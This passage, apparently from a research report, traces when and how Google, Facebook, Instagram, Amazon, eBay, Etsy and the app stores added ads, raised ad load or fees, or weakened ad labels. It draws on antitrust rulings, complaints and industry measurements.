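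User numbers may still help identify the right comparison. ChatGPT passed 100 million monthly users in January 2023 (Chow, 2023, *How ChatGPT Managed to Grow Faster Than TikTok or Instagram*) and had no ads for another three years. It might therefore have more in common with services that also had no ads when they reached that size: Instagram, TikTok, WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord and Threads. Their median wait from launch to the first ad was 5.7 years, but it falls to 3.1 if Snapchat belongs in the group. Because one doubtful case can change the median by more than two years, the group is too small to give a precise forecast.

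### Services that never carried ads

All fourteen services in the table eventually had ads, but at least three others that meet the same entry rule never did.

Wikipedia opened in January 2001 and has not sold advertising in almost 26 years, though it shows large banners asking for donations. Google+, Google's social network, opened in June 2011 and closed to consumers in April 2019 without ads in its feed. Google said that 300 million people used the feed each month, but that was a generous count. Vine, Twitter's app for six-second videos, opened in January 2013 and lasted four years. Brands paid its popular users for endorsements, but Vine itself appears to have sold no ad space.

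Wikipedia, Vine and Google+ are all censored cases. Wikipedia could still introduce ads, whereas Vine and Google+ shut down before introducing any. Vine and Google+ belonged to companies that relied on advertising revenue, so they might well have carried ads eventually if they had succeeded. Counting these two as services that would never have had ads would be as misleading as leaving them out.

All three went longer than the median without ads, but adding them raises it only from 3.1 to 3.6 years. The list still omits Gmail and the Chinese messaging app WeChat, which also meet the entry rule. Gmail had ads from its first limited test in 2004, while WeChat waited four years. Adding both leaves the median at 3.6 years.

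A sale does not end the count of years to the first ad, as a closure does. Instagram and WhatsApp were both sold before they had any ads, but people went on using the same apps, so the years after the sale also count.

### What founders said beforehand

Several founders spoke against advertising before their services adopted it. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998), which introduced Google to other researchers while its founders were still students, includes an appendix on why they distrusted ads. They expected search engines that depended on advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

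"The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine", the 1998 paper on Google's prototype, gives the example of a search for "cellular phone". The prototype ranked a study of how phones distract drivers among the top results, which the paper says a search engine taking money for phone ads would have trouble justifying to its advertisers. It also describes a major search engine that did not return an airline's homepage when people searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad on that search, which it would not have needed if the search engine had worked properly, so better results could reduce a search engine's revenue.

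This was an argument, not a promise, and Google was selling ads within two years. It did follow part of the argument, stating in its 2004 filing that it takes no payment for ranking or inclusion in its results and that it marks its ads clearly. But those policies don't address the airline example, in which poor results made money even though no one paid for a ranking. Google's original business was licensing its search technology to other websites, which could have been an alternative to ads, but advertising brought in 94% of its revenue by 2002 and 99% by 2004.

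Facebook's early denial was even weaker. In May 2004, its spokesman Chris Hughes told a student reporter that the site was "not out there to make money from advertising", according to Quartz. Co-founder Eduardo Saverin had been pitching advertisers since April, at rates as low as $1 per thousand views. Hughes may have meant only that the ads were to pay for servers, since the company said at the time that it just needed to cover its costs.

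WhatsApp's founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, were committed to keeping the app free of ads. They had encountered the advertising business at Yahoo and disliked it. New users could read a statement by Koum on why the app carried no ads (reprinted in Mother Jones, *WhatsApp, Bought by Facebook for $19 Billion, Promotes a Radical Anti-Corporate Message*, 2014). Koum also kept a note from Acton taped to his desk that read "No Ads! No Games! No Gimmicks!" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *WhatsApp introduces ads, fulfilling a plan its cofounders hated*, 2025).

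When Jan Koum and Brian Acton sold WhatsApp to Facebook in 2014, Facebook assured them that it would stay free of ads. They made users a narrower promise of "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication". They later fought with Facebook's managers over ads and data sharing. Acton suggested charging people who sent more than a set number of messages, and Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, replied that this wouldn't scale. Acton took this to mean that it wouldn't make as much money. Acton left in 2017 and Koum in 2018, and the ads came in 2025. They appear only in the Updates tab, so Meta can say that they don't interrupt anyone's chats. This arguably keeps the founders' promise to users, but not Facebook's assurance to the founders.

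Telegram used to advertise itself as free forever, with no ads. In December 2020, its founder, Pavel Durov, announced plans to make money and promised only that private and group chats would stay free of ads. Sponsored messages appeared in public channels in 2021.

WhatsApp and Telegram both waited far longer than the median to run ads. Their founders' pledges might explain the delay, but so might the type of product, since both are messaging apps and Discord, another messaging app, waited almost nine years. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of the pledge from that of the product.

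Wikipedia is the clearest example of a platform that kept its pledge not to run ads. In early 2002, Larry Sanger, one of its founders, mentioned that the company then paying for the site might start selling ads on it. Many of the Spanish-language volunteers left and copied the articles into their own encyclopedia, as Wikipedia's free licence allowed. In response, Jimmy Wales, the other founder, ruled out advertising, and a non-profit foundation took over the site in 2003. Volunteers could have copied the whole site again if the foundation had introduced ads, and it had no shareholders pressing it to do so.

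In 2018, after leaving WhatsApp, Acton put $50 million into a new non-profit foundation for Signal, a private messaging app that runs on donations and has never carried ads. Signal probably has fewer than 100 million monthly users, so it falls outside the entry rule.

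## How advertising grew in search and social media

The first ads on Google and Facebook were easy to ignore, and most complaints about the two sites concern later changes. The companies added more ads, moved them to better positions, made the labels fainter and left less room for unpaid results and posts. These changes are harder to date than a first ad because a company can make most of them without an announcement.

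### Google's fading labels

Google's early ads ran above the search results and in a column to their right, with coloured backgrounds to set them apart. *Google's Advertisement Labeling in 2014* (Edelman, 2014) measured those backgrounds from 2002 onwards on a scale where 1 is white. The ads on the right turned white in 2004. The background of the top ads faded from 0.934 in 2004 to 0.947 in 2008 and 0.971 in 2011, losing more than half of its contrast with the page.

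The colour also kept changing. In April 2007, after months of testing, Google switched the top ads from blue to yellow. It also began requiring people to click an ad's top line to visit the advertiser, whereas before they could click anywhere in the coloured box (Google, 2007). Google probably lost some accidental clicks as a result, so not every change was bad for users. The top ads turned green for a short time in 2008 and violet in 2010, then went back to yellow in 2011, according to Search Engine Land's *A visual history of Google ad labeling in search results*. Google also changed the heading "Sponsored Links" to "Ads", as Search Engine Land's *Google Does Away With “Sponsored Links” Label, Now Ads Are Labeled “Ads”* reported. The new heading was plainer, and Edelman had long objected to the old one.

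In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, told search engines that they had got worse at separating ads from other results. It recommended more prominent shading, a clear border, or both. Google did neither, and at the end of that year it began testing ads with no shading. In 2014 it gave each ad a yellow "Ad" label, which Edelman found small enough to fit inside an "o" of the Google logo.

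Google's ad label then lost its distinct colour. In June 2016 Google made it green (Search Engine Roundtable, *It's Official*, 2016), the same colour as the web address in both paid and unpaid listings. In February 2017 the label was reduced to green letters with a thin green outline (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Testing New Simple Black Ad Label*, 2019). In May 2019 Google introduced a plain black "Ad" on phones and put each unpaid site's icon in the same position, giving both kinds of listing the same layout. It brought the design to desktop computers in January 2020, and so many people complained that it started trying alternatives almost at once.

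Google gave reasons for the changes. Sundeep Jain, who oversaw its text ads, said in 2016 that the company wanted fewer colours on the page. In 2019 Google said more than two-thirds of people in its tests found the new results quicker to scan. But a page can be quicker to scan because the ads look like everything else. Neither reason shows how many people could still pick out the ads.

Labels have since become clearer, so a forecast in 2020 that they would keep getting fainter would have been wrong. Google began marking ads with the word "Sponsored" in bold on its own line (Search Engine Land, *Google Ads label is now a bold black text Sponsored label*). In October 2025, it introduced one larger "Sponsored results" label for each group of text ads, in place of the separate label on each ad. The new label stays on screen as people scroll, and a button lets them hide the group. Search consultants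 had noticed on 24 September that the separate labels were gone (PPC Land, 2025). Even without them, the new design is probably the clearest since Google dropped the shading.

### More ads above the results

Google made its biggest change to the position of ads on 19 February 2016. It removed text ads from the right-hand column of its desktop pages and raised the maximum number above the results from three to four, according to ClickZ's *Google removes right hand side ads for desktop searches*. Product ads with pictures stayed on the right. Google told Fortune (2016) that it had designed the layout for "highly commercial" searches, where it would give people more relevant results and advertisers better performance. Pete Meyers of Moz, a search marketing company, found four ads above the results on 19% of the searches he tested, Search Engine Roundtable reported. He did not test a random sample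 of searches, so the share across all searches may have been quite different.

Google had removed the ads from a whole column and added one ad slot at the top, so many pages probably had fewer text ads in total. But a person reading down the page could now see four ads before the first unpaid result, so counting ads would miss most of the effect.

*A US judge just called Google the ‘highest quality search engine’* (2024), from the Australian research centre ADM+S, compares Google's results for the word "hotel" in 2013, 2016 and 2024. By 2024 sponsored links filled much of the screen and the main results began near the bottom. This search is close to a worst case, because hotels and booking sites pay heavily to advertise on it. Google has kept its limit of four text ads in a group, but it now also sells ads in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search.

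### What advertisers pay

A company can also earn more from the same number of ads by raising their price. The evidence that Google did this is unusually good because the US Justice Department and 11 states sued it in October 2020 and the case went to trial. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that go with it.

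Mehta found that Google had profitably raised text-ad prices well above the competitive level, according to the extracts in the Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*. Google did so through "barely perceptible and rarely announced tweaks to its ad auctions", according to a passage that AdExchanger quotes.

Such a tweak is hard to see because of how the auctions work. The winner generally pays just enough to beat the runner-up, after an adjustment for how likely each ad is to attract clicks. Suppose two shoe shops have equally good ads, and one would pay up to $5 a click and the other up to $2. The first shop wins and pays about $2. If Google now treats the second shop's ad as 50% more likely to attract clicks than it is, the first shop still wins but pays about $3. Its bid and the position of its ad have not changed, so to an outsider the higher price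 looks like the result of tougher competition. The trial covered one such technique, which Google's staff called "squashing".

*Google Quality Issues*, from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, reports that Google did not dispute that prices had risen. Google described the changes as experiments, saying it can never be sure how much an ad is worth to the advertiser. Experimenting is a sensible way to find a price, but a company with close rivals loses customers when an experiment goes too far. Mehta found that the only apparent limits on Google were advertisers' complaints and bad publicity. Google's advertising revenue rose from nearly $47 billion in 2014 to over $146 billion in 2021, according to AdExchanger, though some of that growth came from more searches and clicks rather than higher prices.

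Advertisers also got less for their money. Mehta found that Google gave them less information about the searches that triggered their ads and stopped letting them opt out of keyword matching, which also shows ads on searches similar to the words the advertiser chose. Searchers would not have noticed either change, though they may have paid for part of it through higher prices for the advertised products.

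In his September 2025 remedies ruling, Judge Mehta refused to break up Google, a decision that the campaign group Public Knowledge denounced. He ordered Google to disclose material changes to its ad auctions, which makes it harder to change them quietly, but did not make it restore the old keyword controls.

### Whether the results got worse

A search engine can raise ad prices and still have good results. Mehta's ruling called Google the highest-quality search engine, but it also cited an internal study in which Google concluded that it could considerably lower the quality of its results without losing revenue, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*. The study is evidence that Google had little to lose from making search worse, but it doesn't show that Google did so.

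In a filing reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Court Document Says Search Quality Continues To Improve*, Google responded that quality had kept improving, as measured by its internal "IS" score, for which it sets yearly goals. Google chose that score, and it is unclear how much it reflects the ads that people have to get past.

The best-known outside measurement of search quality is a 2024 German study by Bevendorff and colleagues, which followed 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Most of the results came from pages with affiliate links, which earn a commission when readers buy something, although only a small share of product reviews on the web use them. Pages with more affiliate links tended to have simpler text. The search engines acted against spam, but the improvements were temporary.

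The study supports the complaint that review searches return a lot of junk. It lasted one year, so it doesn't show a long decline, and it covers a type of search that attracts spam. All three search engines had the problem, so Google's ads cannot be the whole explanation. DuckDuckGo relies heavily on Bing, though, so it is not really a separate test.

Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes (2024), in *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search*, blame the ranking method, rather than advertising, for the decline in search quality. Google originally treated links to a page as votes for it. Once a high ranking was worth money, site owners had a reason to manufacture links, and the number of links became a worse guide to quality. The argument is theoretical and the paper doesn't measure the decline, but if it is right, search would have deteriorated somewhat even if Google had never sold an ad.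 A forecaster should therefore be careful about attributing every decline in quality to charging.

### The fall in Facebook's organic reach

On Facebook, ads compete for space with posts from friends and from Pages, the public profiles of businesses, publishers and clubs. In February 2012 Facebook told businesses that a Page's posts reached an average of 16% of its fans, according to The Next Web's *We are the 16%* (2013). Many had assumed the share was much higher.

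HuffPost's *Facebook Explains How Often Your Posts Actually Get Seen* reported that Facebook released the figure while launching Reach Generator, a paid product that Facebook said could raise a Page's reach from 16% of its fans to 75% in a month. The two numbers may not be comparable, since a Page would reach more people over a month than with a single post. A Facebook executive said the 16% was only meant to give an order of magnitude.

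The sharpest fall in organic reach seems to have come in 2013 and 2014. Fanpage Karma (2014), a company that sells software for managing Pages, examined 600 Facebook Pages that had more than 1,000 fans and posted at least every other day. By June 2014, 90% of them had lower organic reach than in October 2013, and 41% had lost more than half of it. Only 36 had improved significantly. The company had a commercial interest in alarming its customers, but it tracked the same Pages over time, which is better evidence of a fall than comparing averages from different samples.

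The agency Ogilvy put large brands' organic reach on Facebook at 2% of fans in February 2014 and said it was falling by half a percentage point a month, according to Forrester's *Facebook Has Finally Killed Organic Reach* (2014). At that rate it would have reached zero by the summer. Digiday reported that Facebook would neither confirm nor deny figures in the low single digits. Facebook then announced that from January 2015 it would show people fewer promotional posts from Pages, and that Pages that kept posting them would lose much of their distribution. This was the only step in the decline that Facebook announced and dated in advance.

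The later figures come mostly from Socialinsider, which sells social media analytics. *Only 3.5% of Followers See Your Instagram Posts* (social.plus) gives Socialinsider's averages for 2025, and *Social Media Reach Has a 14% YoY Decrease on Instagram* (Cucu, 2026) gives them for mid-2026.

| Date | Facebook | Instagram | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2012 | 16% | – | Average for Pages, from Facebook, as a rough guide |
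| February 2014 | 2% | – | Large brands only, from Ogilvy |
| 2025 | 1.65% | 3.5% | Brand accounts, from Socialinsider |
| Mid-2026 | 1.80% | 4.90% | Brand accounts, from Socialinsider; 872,075 posts across both sites since January 2025 |

These figures do not form a single series. In November 2016, Facebook announced a stricter way of counting reach (Nieman Lab, 2017), which it applied to Pages' unpaid posts in early 2018. It had counted a person as reached once a post was in their feed, and it switched to counting only posts that appeared on the screen. Facebook expected this to lower reported reach by about 20% on average, although nobody would see fewer posts. The two Socialinsider figures for Instagram are also inconsistent. Cucu reports that reach fell 14% in a year to 4.90%, which implies about 5.7% a year earlier, but Socialinsider's published figure for 2025 was 3.5%, so the sample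 or the method must have changed.

Reach also varies with Page size. In Cucu's data, Facebook Pages with 1,000 to 5,000 followers reach 4.35% of them, and those with 100,000 to a million reach 0.50%. The drop from Facebook's 16% to Ogilvy's 2% is partly due to Ogilvy's figure covering larger Pages. Reach for a typical Page has probably fallen by more than half since 2012, but the 16% and 1.8% figures are not directly comparable.

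Recent changes on Instagram are easier to establish because separate companies measured similar declines. Emplifi, a marketing software firm, found that organic reach fell 30% to 40% during 2025, based on 1.9 million posts by 9,678 brands, according to Net Influencer's *New benchmark data points to diverging platform dynamics*. Net Influencer also reported that another firm, Metricool, found that the average Instagram post reached 9,689 accounts in 2025, down 35% from 14,922 the year before. But the number of accounts connected to Metricool grew by 64% over the same period, and if the new accounts were smaller, they would have lowered the average even if no account lost reach. On Facebook, Metricool found that reach per post rose 51%, so organic reach does not always decline.

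### Do more posts explain it?

In June 2014 Brian Boland, who led the marketing of Facebook's ad products, explained why fewer people were seeing posts from Pages (Facebook, 2014). He wrote that people were sharing far more than before, and that the number of Pages the typical user had liked had grown by over 50% in a year. An average of 1,500 posts could appear each time someone logged on, and Facebook showed the roughly 300 it ranked as most relevant to that person. Boland denied that Facebook had cut reach to make more money.

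In a rough calculation with 300 slots and 1,500 eligible posts, the average post gets into 20% of the feeds it could appear in. (Organic reach would be lower, since some followers don't log on.) If the number of posts doubles to 3,000, that share drops by 10 percentage points, to 10%. If Facebook then gives a tenth of the slots to ads, leaving 270, the share drops by only one more point, to 9%.

Those figures depend on the order of the changes. If the ads had come first, they would have lowered reach by two percentage points, from 20% to 18%. But in either order, the extra posts cut reach in half and the ads cut it by a tenth. Ads alone would have to fill half the feed to halve reach. So Boland was right that the volume of posts matters much more than the slots ads take up.

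The growth in posts still doesn't explain how quickly reach fell. If the number of eligible posts grew by 50% a year, as the number of Pages people had liked did, it would have risen by about 31% in the eight months that Fanpage Karma studied. That would have cut reach by about 24%, yet two in five Pages lost more than half of theirs. Fanpage Karma blamed a change in how Facebook ranked posts, which is also the second half of Boland's explanation.

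Ranking can greatly reduce how many people Pages reach, even without any ads or extra posts. Suppose that 900 of the 1,500 eligible posts come from Pages, and Facebook gives Pages 90 of the 300 slots. The average Page post then appears in 10% of feeds. If Facebook decides that people would rather see posts from friends and gives Pages only 45 slots, that falls to 5%. The typical user may be happier with that feed, but businesses have a new reason to buy ads. The reach figures would be the same whether Facebook made the change for its users or for its revenue, and Boland's post went on to advise businesses that paid ads would reach people more predictably.

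Posts from accounts that a person doesn't follow are a newer source of competition for space. In 2014 the 1,500 eligible posts came mostly from friends and from Pages the user had liked. Meta's apps now recommend short videos from strangers, called Reels, chosen from an enormous pool. In a ruling on Meta, the U.S. District Court (2025) found that the share of time Americans spent on friends' posts fell by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram in the two years to January 2025. It attributed this mainly to friends posting less. Recommended videos can reduce a brand's reach among its own followers while bringing in viewers who never followed it, which may help explain why studies that count followers disagree with studies that count viewers.

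### How much of the feed is advertising

Few people outside Meta have measured ad load directly. Loomer, who trains people to advertise on Facebook, counted 25 ads among 373 items in his feed, or 6.7%, at about the time of Boland's post. *Large-scale analysis of user exposure to online advertising in Facebook* (Arrate, González Cabañas and colleagues, 2018) used data from a browser plug-in that recorded the ads people saw between October 2016 and May 2018. Ads made up 10% to 15% of items in the news feed. The median user saw 70 ads a week, but more than half of them were in the column beside the feed, which phones don't have. The 5,468 users were not typical, because they had chosen to install a tool that told them how much money Facebook made from them, and the study covered only desktop and laptop computers.

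The Meta ruling reports that ad load in Facebook's mobile feed tripled from 2014 to 2022. If it started at Loomer's figure of around 6.7%, it would have reached about 20% of items. These percentages are only a guess, since they rest on one person's count, but the tripling comes from trial evidence.

Meta also publishes the growth in the number of ads it shows across all its apps, which was 18% in 2022, 28% in 2023 and 11% in 2024. Over those three years the number of ads rose 68%, while the number of people using the apps each day grew about 19%, from 2.82 billion to 3.35 billion. The average daily user therefore saw roughly 40% more ads a day. Some of this increase may not reflect a higher ad load, because people also see more ads when they spend longer on the apps or scroll faster.

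### The FTC's case against Meta

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020, alleging that it had kept an illegal monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Since Facebook and Instagram have always been free, the FTC could not point to a price rise. It argued that Meta had steadily increased ad load, that users dislike ads, and that this amounted to charging them more for the same service. The FTC also argued that a company facing real competition could not have done this profitably.

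Judge James Boasberg rejected the argument in November 2025 and ruled for Meta. He accepted that ad load had risen and that people would prefer fewer ads, but found the preference slight because people who are shown no ads on Facebook spend only 7% more time on it. He also held that ads are just one part of an app's quality, and that Meta had added many features in the same years. Above all, he held that the harm from an ad depends on how good the ad is. People had become steadily more likely to buy something or sign up after seeing Meta's ads, which he took as a sign that the ads had become more relevant.

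The ruling also includes an economic argument that Meta would have imposed today's ad load years ago if that had been profitable, so the ads must have become less of a burden since then. This is the weakest part of the reasoning, because a platform that is still recruiting users may, as the economic models predict, hold back on ads because it expects to earn more later, and then increase the burden on people who have settled in.

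The ruling describes Meta doing something very similar with each new feature. Meta showed few ads in its mobile app until people had adopted it and then, in Boasberg's words, "squeezed it for all it was worth". It launched Stories, its disappearing photos and videos, with almost no ads and then added more. By the time of the trial, it had begun to do the same with Reels.

Meta also sets ad load for each person, showing more ads to those it expects to cut back their use least. Average ad load therefore understates how many ads its most attached users see. Boasberg's ruling makes clear that Meta does this, but he found no evidence that it did so based on how much people valued friends' posts, as the FTC had argued.

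Boasberg found it impossible to believe that people would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of ten years ago. He may well be right, but the apps could have improved and still be worse than they would have been with fewer ads. He left that possibility open and said that such a comparison is hard to prove directly. The FTC also had to show that Meta was a monopoly in 2025, and once the court counted TikTok and YouTube as rivals, Meta had only about 30% of the time people spent on these apps. Meta's victory is therefore weak evidence that extra ads did no harm.

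### From the first ad to the later steps

Google ran ads within a year and a half of launch and Facebook within a few months, but most of the changes that people complain about came much later. The worst came about a decade after the first ads, so the date of the first ad is a poor measure of when advertising made the service worse. The table leaves out Google's changes to its ad auction because they were gradual. It also over-represents documented steps, so the earliest small increases in advertising are probably missing.

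A company that already knows how to sell ads may also move through these steps faster. Meta added Reels to Instagram in 2020 and was raising its ad load there within five years.

| Platform | Later step | Date | Years after its first ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Ads on the right lose their shading | 2004 | About 4 |
| Google | Top ads lose their shading and get a small label | 2014 | About 14 |
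| Google | Up to four text ads above the results, none on the right | February 2016 | 16 |
| Google | Plain black label on phones | May 2019 | 19 |
| Google | Larger label and a button to hide ads | October 2025 | Nearly 26 |
| Facebook | Pages can pay to reach more of their own fans | February 2012 | About 8 |
| Facebook | 90% of 600 Pages below their October 2013 reach | June 2014 | About 10 |
| Facebook | Announced cut to promotional posts | January 2015 | Nearly 11 |
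| Facebook | Mobile ad load at three times its 2014 level | 2022 | About 18 |
| Instagram | Brands' organic reach falls 30–40% in a year | 2025 | About 12 |

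## Fee increases in marketplaces and ride-hailing

An extra ad on Facebook costs users an amount of annoyance that nobody can measure well. Marketplaces and ride-hailing apps take money, so a rise in their charges should be easier to date and to size. The usual measure is the take rate:

take rate = platform revenue ÷ gross sales or fares

Gross sales are everything the buyers paid. Most arguments about take rates are really about which payments count as platform revenue.

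Suppose a shop sells a lamp on Amazon for $40. Amazon keeps a 15% commission, or $6. The shop also pays Amazon $10 to store, pack and deliver the lamp, and spends $4 per lamp sold on ads in Amazon's search results. The take rate, Amazon's share of the sale price, is 15% if only the commission counts, 40% with delivery, and 50% with ads as well. If Amazon raises its delivery charge by 30%, to $13, the take rate including all three charges rises to 57.5%, while the commission stays at 15%.

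The 50% figure overstates the cost of selling on Amazon, because the shop would have to deliver the lamp anyway. If another warehouse company would do it for $8, only $2 of Amazon's delivery charge is extra, and the take rate falls to $12 out of $40, or 30%. The ads may also bring in sales the shop would otherwise have missed. But if every lamp shop buys ads just to keep the position it used to get for free, the ads work like a fee.

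### Amazon's fees

Amazon opened its Marketplace to outside sellers in November 2000. Its commission in most categories has been 15% for over a decade, according to Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Takes a 50% Cut of Sellers' Revenue*. A list of commission increases would therefore miss the growth in Amazon's total share of sellers' revenue, which Marketplace Pulse estimates rose from about 40% in 2017 to more than 50% in 2022.

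Marketplace Pulse used the accounts of a sample of sellers, who typically paid Amazon 15% in commission, 20% to 35% for storage and delivery, and up to 15% for advertising and promotions. These add up to between 35% and 65%, so "half" is a rough middle. The estimate applies to sellers who use Amazon's warehouses. Sellers who ship their own goods pay Amazon much less but cover the cost of shipping themselves.

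The increase came from fees that are nominally optional. The FTC alleges that Amazon raised its average delivery and storage fees by about 30% between 2020 and 2022 (Bartz, 2023, *FTC's Amazon complaint zeros in on seller prices, logistics*). American consumer prices rose about 13% over the same period, so inflation explains some but probably not all of the increase. In April 2022 Amazon added a 5% "fuel and inflation" surcharge, which Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Tracker* lists among Amazon's fee increases. The surcharge applied to the delivery fee rather than the sale price, so it would have been 50 cents on the $40 lamp.

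In 2024 Amazon introduced a fee for spreading sellers' stock among its warehouses and another for sellers who let their stock run low. Sellers told Fortune (2024) that it felt like "10 years' worth of increases and changes" at once. Amazon left its American commission and delivery fees unchanged in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Seller Fees*, and changed them again on 15 January 2026.

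Knox (2026), in *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing*, still puts Amazon's share at about half of every dollar. Knox works for the campaign group behind the similar figure in Doctorow's book, but Marketplace Pulse's estimate also matches. Knox also reports that Amazon now holds sellers' money for days or weeks longer than it used to, which take rates don't include. A seller who has to borrow at 12% a year to cover a two-week delay loses about another 0.5% of sales.

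### The FTC's cases against Amazon

The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, accusing it of illegally maintaining a monopoly. They estimated that some sellers pay Amazon 50% of their revenue and called advertising "virtually necessary for sellers to do business" (Fortune, 2023).

The FTC also alleges in the complaint that Amazon replaced relevant search results with paid ones and knowingly increased the number of "junk ads". In one example that an Amazon executive had collected, someone searching for water bottles saw an ad for buck urine, which hunters use as a scent, according to a less redacted version of the complaint described in Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Amazon boosted junk ads, deleted messages to thwart antitrust probe, FTC says* (2023). Amazon executives allegedly wrote that they would be "crazy not to" show more ads. They also allegedly knew that good unpaid results could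 hardly compete with "barely relevant sponsored content", according to Search Engine Land's *Amazon’s ‘secret ad pricing scheme’ revealed in previously redacted documents*.

The FTC chose these extracts to help its case, and a few absurd ads don't show how often shoppers see such ads. The extracts are still better evidence than outsiders' complaints because they come from people who could see the data. Amazon said at the time that the suit was "wrong on the facts and the law", as The Verge reported. Amazon (2026) argues that its unpaid results had come to favour old products with many reviews, and that ads helped shoppers find newer ones. Its example is a person who searched for phone cables and discovered portable chargers. The FTC's and Amazon's accounts could both be true of different ads. A holdout group of shoppers who saw fewer ads would show which effect is larger.

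The case mainly targets a pricing rule through which Amazon's fees could raise prices at other shops. The FTC says that if Amazon finds a product cheaper elsewhere, it removes the seller's offer from the Buy Box, the panel where most people click to buy. Suppose a seller needs $20 from each sale after fees. If Amazon takes 50%, the seller must charge $40 there, but it could charge $25 on its own site, where selling costs 20%. Advertising the $25 price would lose it the Buy Box, so it may charge $40 in both places. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that the FTC and the states estimate the cost of Amazon's pricing rules to American consumers at more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says the rules protect customers' trust.

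No court has decided the case yet. Judge John Chun will hear it in Seattle without a jury, and the trial is due to begin on 29 March 2027. That date could slip. After a California judge called the January start of a related state trial unrealistic, the two sides argued over whether to keep the March date, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

On 31 August 2026 the FTC and 22 state attorneys general filed a separate suit over Amazon's ad prices, with allegations that resemble the findings about Google's ad auctions. Amazon had told advertisers for years that the winner of an auction pays about a cent more than the runner-up's bid. The complaint alleges that from 2019 Amazon added a surcharge after the auction that could raise the price to the winner's full bid. An advertiser who bid $5 against a rival's $2 would expect to pay $2.01 but might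 pay $5. According to PPC Land (2026), the complaint cites internal reports in which the share of clicks charged at the full bid rose from 4% in autumn 2020 to 79.1% in 2024. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Amazon for Deceptive Digital Advertising Sales* (2026) puts the surcharges at over $20 billion in total. Amazon's advertising revenue in 2025 alone was almost $69 billion, according to NPR's *The U.S. sues Amazon again*.

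Amazon replies that no advertiser ever pays more than it bid, and that the average cost of a click on its main search ads stayed flat after inflation from 2019 to 2024. It also says clicks became 24% more likely to lead to a sale between 2021 and 2025, which would mean that an advertiser who had been spending $4 on ads for each lamp sold would now spend about $3.20. But Amazon also reports that average winning bids fell by half. If the price of a click held steady meanwhile, prices moved much closer to bids, as the FTC describes. The flat price is therefore much weaker evidence that advertisers were not harmed, though the fall in bids doesn't prove that they lost money, because it may be partly due to Amazon starting to favour relevant ads with lower bids.

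### eBay and Etsy

eBay opened as a free auction site in September 1995 and was charging sellers within months. In January 2005 it announced its fourth yearly round of rises in a row, according to Gray (2005), in *EBay Hikes Rates*, so the run had begun by 2002, at most six and a half years after launch. Gray reports increases of up to 60%, but the rates in the article imply more for some sellers. eBay's commission on a $1,000 piece of industrial equipment went from $28.13 to $50.75, a rise of 80%. eBay cut some charges for people selling vehicles in the same announcement.

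Later changes were smaller. In 2013, eBay raised the commission for occasional sellers to 10%, capped at $250, and lowered some fees for its busiest sellers, according to *eBay to overhaul fees this spring*. In February 2023, it raised American fees by at most 0.35 percentage points in any category, according to Steiner, who covers eBay for its sellers. ChannelX's *eBay.com final value fees increase 0.35%* (2025) describes another increase of up to 0.35 points two years later.

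Much of the increase in the headline rate, from 10% in 2013 to more than 13% in most American categories by 2025, comes from including payment processing in the fee. In 2013, sellers paid PayPal separately for processing, at about 2.9%, so their combined rate was already about 12.9%.

eBay has also cut fees. In Britain a private seller of a £50 used dress paid about £6.91, made up of 12.8% of the price, a fixed 30p and a small regulatory charge. eBay abolished those fees for used clothing, as Which?'s *eBay scraps fees for selling pre-owned clothing* explains, and then for private sellers generally. One likely reason is Vinted, a second-hand clothing app that charges buyers and lets people sell for nothing. But in 2025 eBay introduced a fee on the buyers of private sellers' goods, according to Value Added Resource's *More Fees, Less Margin*. Competition changed who paid more than whether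 anyone paid. eBay's business sellers in Britain and Germany got no such relief, and their fees rose again in 2026.

Etsy, a marketplace for handmade goods, opened in June 2005 and kept its commission at 3.5% for 13 years. It raised the rate to 5% on 16 July 2018 (Sperling, *Etsy Plans to Raise Seller Fees and Invest More in Attracting Buyers*, 2018). It also began to charge commission on shipping, because some sellers had been avoiding the fee by setting low prices and high shipping charges. In April 2022, it raised the rate again, to 6.5%. More than 14,000 of its over 5 million sellers closed their shops for a week in protest (Retail Brew, *Etsy sellers on the platform’s transaction-fee hikes*, 2022).

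Etsy's commission on a scarf that sells for $30 plus $6 shipping more than doubled in under four years, from $1.05 before 2018 to $1.80 after the first increase and $2.34 after the second. The rate itself rose by 43% and then 30%, but the first increase also extended the commission to shipping. In 2020 Etsy started placing ads for its sellers' goods on other websites. When a buyer came through one of those ads, a seller with more than $10,000 in yearly sales owed another 12% of the order, or $4.32 on the scarf, and could not opt out. The gap between Etsy's increases is 3.7 years if only commission rises count, and about two years if the ad fee counts too.

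Etsy's finance chief, Rachel Glaser, said the company would put much of the extra money from the 2022 rise back into the marketplace (Fortune, 2022). Sellers could earn more overall if the marketing this funded brought them enough new buyers. A seller who kept $15 from the $36 scarf order before the rise would keep 54 cents less after it, and would need about 4% more sales to earn the same total. Outsiders cannot tell whether sellers got those extra sales, because Etsy did not keep a comparison group on the old fee.

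### App stores, where the fee went down

Apple opened its App Store in July 2008 and took 30% of the price of apps and digital purchases. It has never raised that rate. In 2016 it lowered its share of subscriptions to 15% after a customer's first year, and in January 2021 it cut its commission to 15% for developers who earn up to $1 million a year from the store. That July, Google cut its commission to 15% on each developer's first $1 million a year.

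Apple's App Store commission cut helped many developers without costing Apple much. Sensor Tower, an analytics firm, estimated that about 98% of the developers who earned money from the store qualified but brought in less than 5% of its revenue. If Apple charges 15% on 5% of revenue and 30% on the rest, its overall take rate is 29.25%, down less than one percentage point.

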